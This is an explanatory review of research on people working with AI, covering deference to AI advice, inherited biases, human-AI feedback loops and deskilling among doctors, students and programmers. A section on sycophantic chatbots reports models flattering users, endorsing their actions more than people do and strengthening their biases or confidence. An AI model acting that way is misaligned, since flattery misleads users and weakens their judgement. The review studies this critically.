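If people follow an AI on a random share of cases and use their own judgement on the rest, their expected accuracy lies between what they would achieve alone and what the AI would. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake online reviews in which the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI. We would expect 69 per cent if people had followed the AI on a randomly chosen 78 per cent of the reviews and ignored it on the rest.

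A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. Suppose an AI gets 700 of 1,000 cases right and a person catches half of its 300 errors. Together they beat the AI alone if the person spoils fewer than 150 of the 700 right answers, or 21 per cent. If the AI gets 950 right and the person still catches half of its errors, they must spoil fewer than 25 of the 950, or under 3 per cent. Better AI is therefore harder to improve on, even if people get no worse at catching errors.

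The kidney doctors went wrong mainly by rejecting good advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. The risk from wrong suggestions was probably higher than one in 69, though, because the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5's suggestion was right.

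Experienced people may be more reluctant than others to take good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. The kidney trial found no clear difference by experience, but it was too small to rule one out.

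People and AI together can be more accurate than either alone if they make different mistakes and something other than a person's confidence determines whose answer is used. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Groups that combined the two were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because their errors tended to cancel out. This shows that human judgement can add information that an AI lacks, but not that one doctor looking at one AI's answer will make good use of it. The benefit also shrinks when people and AI make the same mistakes, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out is a danger when both draw on the same literature and data.

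### When errors are rare but irregular

Many of the experiments on surrender and confidence used an AI that was wrong half the time or more. The best current models are wrong far less often on short questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent correctly on a single try, and the weakest, a small and fast Google model, answered 69 per cent.

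The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so these error rates don't represent everyday use and are probably higher than the models' rates on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. The results are more useful for showing where models still make errors.

The errors are hard to predict, even for a user who has seen the model answer a similar question correctly. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question six times. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on just one of the four variants. Asking a second AI may not help, because different models often failed on the same variant, as 15 of the 18 did in one group.

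The models also do not reliably warn their users. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7 per cent of their failures, Google's in 14 per cent and Anthropic's in 39 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the Anthropic models' hedging may not be a useful warning.

The models also tended to make errors on questions that people answer well, and across types of question their accuracy was negatively correlated with people's. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were among their worst at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The break-even formula assumes that people do equally well on the questions the models get right and the ones they get wrong. Because that assumption fails here, deferring to the models is more harmful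 than the formula implies. But people also have a good idea of what to check, since about three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Deferring to such a model is still reasonable in most cases. People who tried one question from each group, without calculators or other tools, got 90.8 per cent right, and this overstates their accuracy because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Suppose someone checks the best model's answers by working through 1,000 such questions, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model makes 22 errors, and the person gets about 20 of those questions right. But the person also gets about 90 questions wrong that the model got right, so when the two disagree, the model is right about four times out of five. Someone who always trusted their own answer would lower the score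 from 97.8 to 90.8 per cent. Checking helps only if the person looks again at each disagreement and can tell who made the mistake.

Checking also takes a long time. People needed about a minute for a typical picture question, so 1,000 checks would take nearly 17 hours and catch about 20 errors, or one every 50 minutes. Few people would keep that up. Jones and colleagues also found that people who have seen an assistant be right every time are more likely to give up a right answer when it misleads them than people who have seen it fail, even though it is sensible to trust an assistant more after seeing it be right every time.

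Weighing an AI's advice tires people even when the advice contains no errors. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of three radiology departments. In two of them, doctors found the AI so demanding that they saved themselves effort by no longer using its output in their judgements. People who use a more accurate system can save the same effort by accepting all of its advice, and for a long time they will see little reason not to.

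Rare errors matter more when a task has many steps. An AI that gets each step right 97.8 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 64 per cent of the time (0.978²⁰), assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A person may therefore have good reason to check the finished work even if they would be right to accept any single step.

A check is worthwhile when:

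chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Fifty minutes of work for each error caught is worthwhile if the error is a fatal dose of a drug, but not if it is a miscount of the mugs in a picture.

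## Biases that AI passes on to people, and whether they last

Suppose a trainee doctor works for a year with software that labels a harmless kind of mole as cancer. If the trainee keeps making that mistake after the hospital removes the software, the software has changed how the trainee judges moles. Ganapini and colleagues consider this kind of persistence very important. They write that it "directly tests for colonization rather than mere off-loading", because offloading a task should leave a person's unaided judgement unchanged. They also argue that Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender ends when the consultation ends, so cognitive surrender can't easily explain a bias that remains after a person stops using the AI.

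But persistence alone isn't evidence of colonization, since a trainee could also keep a mistake learned from a senior colleague. Surrender can also lead to learning, because a person who accepts the same wrong answer twenty times may well remember it. A bias inherited from AI would be evidence of colonization only if it were stronger, longer-lasting or harder to correct than one inherited from a bad teacher.

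### An invented disease

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a made-up disease from images of tissue, each with 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Some participants also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", from a fictitious AI. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 images, but it mislabelled every sample that was 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. The first ten images included none of these samples, so that people had time to start trusting the AI.

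In the first experiment, 169 students classified the images with or without the AI. On average, those with it got 2.2 of the ten mislabelled samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 images that everyone classified alone. People who had used the AI got 18 per cent of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5 per cent for those who had not, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI gave the answer that matched its error for an average of 2.9 of these five samples, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

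Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The second seems more likely, because careless people would have made mistakes on all kinds of samples, and these participants got only about 2 per cent of the 60/40 samples wrong. They seem to have moved the boundary between positive and negative to match the AI's labels. But scores varied widely, which suggests that a minority made most of the errors.

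A third experiment, with 197 people, found that working alone first didn't protect them. Their error rate on the 40/60 samples rose from 7 per cent alone to 37 per cent once the AI was on. About 81 per cent of them said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. This fits poorly with colonization, which is supposed to work through influence that people can't identify, although people can notice an AI's mistakes without noticing that they have adopted them.

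Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the task with 86 medical students. Students who had used the AI and then worked alone got 26 per cent of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 1 per cent in the control group. This is a large effect on the standard scale for comparing two percentages (*h* = 0.88). The students who had used the AI also did slightly better on the samples it had labelled correctly, making almost no errors, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. That benefit is uncertain because the statistical test appears to treat all of a student's answers as independent.

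### Replications and a warning

Vicente and Matute (2026) reported three more experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. The last had 243 participants, including a group that never had the AI's help. The AI now mislabelled the 60/40 samples, which shows that the earlier results did not depend on something odd about the 40/60 ones.

| Errors on the kind of sample the AI mislabelled (per cent) | With the AI | Afterwards, without it | People who had not used it |
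|---|---|---|---|
| 199 adults, 2023 | 35 | 18 | 5 |
| 197 adults, 2023 | 37 | 33 | 7 |
| 86 medical students, 2025 | 35 | 26 | 1 |
| 243 adults, 2026: no warning | 35 | 24 | 6 |
| 243 adults, 2026: warned beforehand | 32 | 15 | 6 |

The effect is well replicated, though by overlapping teams using nearly the same task. The evidence is also very short-term. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", but their participants started working alone as soon as the AI was switched off. In the last 2026 experiment, the whole task took about 13 minutes.

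The warning was a short message saying that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced the inherited bias, because the warned group's 15 per cent did not differ significantly from the 6 per cent in the group that never had the AI. But the warned group's result did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24 per cent either. Their second experiment, with 198 people, is better evidence that the warning helped. Once the AI was off, warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones (roughly 14 and 28 per cent), and the difference over the whole task is unlikely to be due to chance.

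The wording of a warning may matter too. In the first of the 2026 experiments, people told that 20 per cent of the AI's advice was wrong followed its bad advice less often than people told nothing. The researchers found no clear benefit from telling people that 80 per cent of it was correct, which means the same thing.

Warnings don't always work, since they did not stop writing assistants from shifting people's opinions. But if one message before the task can weaken an inherited bias, the bias is much like the effect of ordinary bad advice. Ganapini and colleagues describe colonization as leaving people with no outside authority to refuse, but the participants who received that message evidently could refuse some of the AI's authority.

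### How a small bias can grow

The researchers in the diagnosis task invented the AI's error, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started with a bias that people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.

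The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It called 65 per cent of new sets sad. The extra bias came from noise in the human answers. If people answered at random but said "sad" 53 per cent of the time, a network trained to predict their answers would do best by saying "sad" every time, and would be right 53 per cent of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this slight bias, the network did say "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, its bias stayed at 3 per cent.

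Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before they started working with the network, they answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent by the last 50 sets. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they were not copying it.

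We can describe one turn of the loop as:

people's new bias = original bias × amplification by the AI × share that people take up

The original bias was about 3.1 percentage points. The network multiplied it by 5, to 15.3, and people adopted about 42 per cent of that, or 6.4 points. One cycle from people to the network and back therefore roughly doubled the bias (5 × 0.42 ≈ 2.1). A bias keeps growing as long as this product stays above 1. Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but they observed only one cycle because they did not train a second network on the people the first had biased. The product would be smaller for an AI trained on cleaner data.

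When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. Participants who had studied the original judgements called 55 per cent of new sets sad, and people who then worked with their answers showed no clear change. To find out why, the researchers told one new group that the network's answers came from a person and another that human answers came from an AI.

| How often people switched after a disagreement (per cent) | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
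|---|---|---|
| Answers from the AI | 33 | 17 |
| Answers from people | 32 | 11 |

The label made a big difference here, unlike in the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues. This counts against Ganapini and colleagues' view that people would defer to a confident human adviser in much the same way. But the "person" was another participant. It is reasonable to expect a trained algorithm to judge hundreds of faces more reliably than a stranger, so a human expert would be a fairer comparison.

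Ganapini and colleagues take AI's larger effect as a sign that it works through a different mechanism from deference. Yet they tell Shaw and Nave that a difference in degree doesn't call for a new system. Glickman and Sharot's experiment offers a simpler explanation, since the network's answers were more biased than the human ones and people trusted anything labelled "AI" more. Ganapini and colleagues also say that the study found "lasting effects", but the network was present throughout the face judgements. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to find out whether the bias lasts.

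The same process can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always correct, one guessed about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was unbiased but erratic. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were small after 30 rounds and larger in follow-up experiments with 150. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. We would expect these results from people learning from feedback, who get better or worse at a task depending on whether the feedback is right.

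The study's last experiment used a situation closer to everyday life. When prompted for pictures of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, looked at some of the generated images for a second and a half at a time, and then chose again. They picked white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent afterwards, while people who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. This is good evidence for the System 0 claim that AI can influence people who see its output without asking it for advice. But participants knew that an AI had made the pictures, and no group saw an equally skewed set of ordinary photographs, which might have had the same effect.

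### Chatbots that agree with their users

A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a bias that its user already has, even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They guess "even numbers going up by two", but the real rule is "any increasing numbers". A chatbot that offers only examples such as 8, 10, 12 gives them correct examples that fit both rules. How much an example should change their mind depends on a ratio:

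odds after = odds before × (chance of the example if the guess is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

If examples were drawn at random from those that fit the real rule, and one in ten of those that fit the wider rule also fitted the guess, each example that fitted the guess would multiply the odds that the guess was right by 10. But a chatbot that always picks examples that fit the guess would offer one whether or not the guess was right, so its examples should leave the odds unchanged. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of the guess and mistakes one of these examples for a random one will become 91 per cent sure.

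In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a rule-discovery task to test the prediction that agreeable feedback makes people more confident without helping them find the rule. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that AI may increase confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of existing beliefs.

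Sycophancy may also affect how people handle arguments with others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the experiments compared sycophantic AI with AI that didn't flatter people, and no group went without AI. The results show that an AI's manner matters, but not whether a flattering AI leaves people worse off than no AI, or whether a critical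 one leaves them better off.

The evidence on politics is similarly mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, with 3,285 people, on topics such as gun control. The researchers warn of AI "echo chambers", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Conlon and Schwardmann's summary is more cautious, saying that standard models had no effect on attitudes, but that models explicitly made more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

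Their own experiment is the broadest test of ordinary chatbots, with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for users' leanings than against them, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

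The extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but did not push people further apart than they would have been deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the flattery they expect and still learn something from the rest of the advice. If an adviser always adds 10 points to whatever you favour, you can subtract 10 and use what is left. The adviser misleads you only if it adds more than you expect. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less.

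A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because an AI that steered everyone to the same wrong answer would also narrow it. Here, accuracy improved slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks with right answers. But people also became more confident that they had made the best decision, including on tasks with no right answer, so AI can make people more certain while making them less extreme.

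The results also weaken an argument in the System 0 proposal. Ganapini and colleagues expect AI built for engagement to reinforce people's existing patterns of thought by giving them what they already find comfortable. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and an ordinary one moved them away from their starting positions. The tasks were mostly about money and policy, though, and people may be less likely to discount flattery when they are upset about a quarrel.

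### Beyond a single session

None of the experiments on inherited bias retested people the next day. Vicente and colleagues call for a washout period, a gap between using the AI and the final test. It would also help to include a human teacher who makes the same mistakes, and to correct everyone's errors afterwards. If bias from the AI lasted longer or resisted correction more than bias from the teacher, that would be evidence of something beyond ordinary learning.

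There is less evidence from outside such experiments. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. A case study can't establish this, but it suggests that clinicians can pick up a model's criteria without being taught them.

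The longest record comes from the board game Go. Vicente and colleagues cite an analysis in which Shin and colleagues compared players' moves before and after the arrival of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Players' own decisions became more accurate and more inventive. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the most likely explanation is that people learned from a program that played better than they did.

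## Skill and effort after working with AI

Go players who learn from a program still have to choose every move of their next game. Many people instead use AI so that they don't have to do a task themselves, and this could harm them in three ways. A doctor who was good at reading scans could get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. A student could hand in good essays all year without learning to write one. And someone who still knows how to do a task could give up on it sooner after getting used to quick answers.

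Each of these needs a different kind of study. To detect deskilling, researchers have to know how well people did before they had AI. They also need a comparison group that carried on without it, because skills change for other reasons too:

skill lost to AI = fall among people who used AI − fall among people who did not

If translators' unaided scores fall from 80 to 70 after a year of working with AI, while those of colleagues who didn't use AI fall from 80 to 76, the loss due to AI is 6 points, not 10.

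To find out whether AI stops people from learning, researchers can randomly assign beginners to practise with or without it, then test everyone unaided. The AI group may improve and still do worse on the test than the other group. To measure persistence, researchers have to let people skip problems and count skips separately from failed attempts, because both score zero.

A drop in performance when the AI is switched off is not evidence that using it reduced people's skill or effort. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes work by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without a technical background. The consultants could do data science with the AI but not after it was taken away, and they had never had the skill themselves.

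### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

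The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their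 habits. Detection fell most at the clinics with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if luck had inflated those rates.

Deskilling alone does not easily explain another of the study's figures. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. After adjustment this difference could be due to chance, but in randomised trials such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Something else, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered the rate both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working unaided.

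In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors had reallocated their skill, paying less attention to spotting growths and more to tasks such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is possible, but the study did not measure how well the doctors did those other tasks. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors do with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

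*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, and two further colonoscopy studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software, and counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

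| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found such a polyp (per cent) | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the margin of error allows a drop of about 5 points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The less experienced doctors also had an average of about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

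Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of vigilance might therefore be temporary. The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It covers a Japanese centre that put detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years, so unaided colonoscopies continued alongside aided ones, much as in Poland. Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study had no beginners.

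One study of deskilling in colonoscopy had a worrying result, and two found no sign of it. None of the studies assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI. Hospitals have good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but not yet to assume that this performance will fall.

### Satellite navigation and the "Google effect"

People worried about losing skills to navigation apps and search engines before they worried about chatbots. Ganapini and colleagues cite a study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020), which tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Among the 13 who returned three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime.

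The follow-up tests deskilling better than the first comparison because it tracks change in the same people. Heavy users also did not report a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which counts against the idea that bad navigators simply use the technology more. But the follow-up included only 13 people, and they chose how much to use the technology. Moving to a new city or no longer exploring on foot might have changed both how much someone used it and how well they navigated.

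The "Google effect" is the tendency to remember less of what we expect to be able to look up. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the trivia remembered more of it than those who believed the computer would save it. In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" after hard questions, which suggested that the questions brought computers and search engines to mind. In 2018 a large project led by Colin Camerer failed to replicate the colour-naming experiment.

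The forgetting effect has replicated somewhat better. Schooler and Storm reproduced it in 2021, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save the information. This condition affects how to interpret the result, since someone who doesn't memorise a phone number because it is safely stored has not become worse at memorising. They haven't learned that number, which matters only if the phone breaks.

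### Learning with an AI's help

Beginners who use AI face a similar problem, because the work they hand over to it may be the practice they need. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without AI.

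During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI.

The hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not improve exam results, even though practice scores had more than doubled. The experiment can't show that withholding answers prevented the harm, because teachers had also supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the plain chatbot often got the mathematics wrong.

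Shen and Tamkin ran their experiment at Anthropic with 52 software developers who had to learn Trio, a library new to them for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half the developers had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

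The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The test came straight after a single task, so it measured what people had learned from that task rather than how good they would become after a year on the job.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent on the quiz. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. Four others, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, took longest, at 31 minutes, and scored lowest, at 24 per cent. The 12 people in the three highest-scoring patterns of use averaged about 69 per cent, close to the 67 per cent of people without AI, so even the best users did not clearly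 learn more than people who worked without the assistant. These groups are tiny, and people who ask about concepts may already have been better programmers.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles in which clues determined the order of six objects. Each solved puzzle earned one point. In the middle phase, two groups could ask an AI, which was always right, to reveal the position of one object. To vary how tempting it was to ask, the researchers deducted 0.1 points per request from one group and 0.18 from the other. A third group had no AI.

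All three groups got faster between the first and last phases, which had no AI. People who never had AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This looks like slower learning rather than deskilling, since no group's average fell. But the difference between cheap help and none could be due to chance.

People who spent a larger share of their time reasoning on their own before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests had no clear relation to improvement. This is also a correlation, and keen people may both work alone for longer and learn faster. But it fits the school and coding experiments, where people did best when they kept doing the part of the task they were supposed to learn.

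Few of these studies tested people again after a delay. One exception is a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025). *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites it for finding lasting deficits in undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people try less hard once AI help ends. In the first two, Americans solved a series of fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

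| Final problems, without AI (per cent) | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 20 | 11 | 57 | 74 |
| Fractions, 585 people | 10 | 7 | 71 | 77 |
| Reading, 168 people | 8 | 1 | 76 | 89 |

The first experiment overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for failed attention checks, removed 26 per cent of the comparison group and only 3 per cent of the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI beforehand. Its gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17 in the first, and its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

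Skipping doesn't explain all of the lower scores. In the second experiment, people who had used AI got about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted right (71 ÷ 90), compared with 83 per cent for the others (77 ÷ 93). The gaps were wider in the other two experiments. The AI group may have lacked practice as well as patience, because the others had worked through the earlier problems themselves.

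People who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst in the second experiment, solving 65 per cent of the final problems and skipping 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that asking for answers caused the harm, since the groups had done about equally well on an earlier test. But another result shows that the groups still differed in ways that test did not detect. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, while people who never had it solved 77 per cent. Both groups had worked without help, so the 12-point gap probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an available AI.

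Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people skipped problems. People may come to expect a problem to take seconds, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. They may also not get the experience of struggling with a problem and solving it, which would have taught them that they could. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant halfway through. Testing them the next day would help distinguish annoyance from the other two explanations, since annoyance should fade quickly.

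The puzzle experiment also suggests that giving up after AI help isn't inevitable. In its final phase, people who had received cheap AI help kept working, spending about 112 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none, and were just as accurate. Wu and colleagues paid people for right answers, whereas Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, so money may have given people a reason to persist, but the tasks differed too much for a firm comparison.

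### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The most famous study in this area is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which measured electrical activity in the brain. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions under the same condition.

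People who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term "cognitive debt" for the harm they suspect builds up when people let AI do such work.

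Neither result shows lasting harm. Someone who writes less of an essay will naturally do less of the mental work of writing and remember less of the wording, but this doesn't tell us whether they have become less able to write without AI.

A fourth session came closer to testing this, but only 18 people took part. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout the earlier sessions. But this was their first unaided essay of the study, so the difference could reflect the comparison group's greater practice at the task. Nine people are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

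In a detailed critique of the study by Kosmyna and her team, Milos Stankovic and colleagues questioned the sample size, the EEG analysis and whether others could reproduce the results, and pointed to inconsistencies in how the paper reported them. Kosmyna and her team asked journalists not to describe their findings as evidence of brain damage or "brain rot". The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay while ChatGPT writes it, but very weak evidence about their brains afterwards.

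### What surveys can add

Surveys cover far more of people's real use of AI than experiments do, but they can't establish what that use causes. Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking and reported more cognitive offloading. But people who find critical thinking difficult or unpleasant may turn to AI more often, and age or education could affect both AI use and critical thinking. A survey that measures people only once also can't show that anyone's thinking got worse.

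Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Participants also said that their effort had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced. These findings are based on people's own impressions of their effort on particular tasks, so they don't show whether using AI made anyone less able to think. For a routine email, putting in less thought may be what the person wanted.

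### The comfort-growth paradox

Riva and his colleagues call the recurring conflict in this research the comfort-growth paradox. As *Position* summarises it, AI makes things comfortable by reducing effort, but relying on that comfort may hold back growth that depends on effort. As a remedy, Riva proposes the scaffolding described in the System 0 design principles, in which the AI acts more like a mentor and gradually withdraws its help as the person improves.

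This is an ordinary conflict between what people want now and what they want later, as with exercise, rather than a paradox. The plain chatbot in the Turkish school is a good example, since it made practice easier but exam results worse.

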